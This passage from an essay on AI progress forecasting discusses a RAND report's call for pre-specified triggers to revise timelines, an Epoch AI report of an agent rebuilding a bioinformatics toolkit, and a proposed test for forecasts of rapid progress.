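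Few other forecasts can be graded yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report written mainly by language models under the researchers' direction, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It recommends naming in advance the observations that should make planners reconsider, such as an AI completing a software project of several weeks by itself, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require people who expect slow progress to revise their assumptions.

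Even these triggers need precise terms. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. This might satisfy the software trigger, or it might be one favourable case, since the agent was copying an existing program and didn't have to decide what to build. A planner would need to specify how many projects, and of what kind, would satisfy the trigger.

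Both of RAND's examples would move forecasts earlier. People who already expect rapid progress need triggers that would move their forecasts later, and each trigger has to be something failing to happen by a set date. For a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027, one reasonable test would be to give agents the questions from ten randomly chosen unpublished papers. The forecast should move later if, by the middle of that year, agents can't answer them well enough for the original authors to accept at least half of the results.
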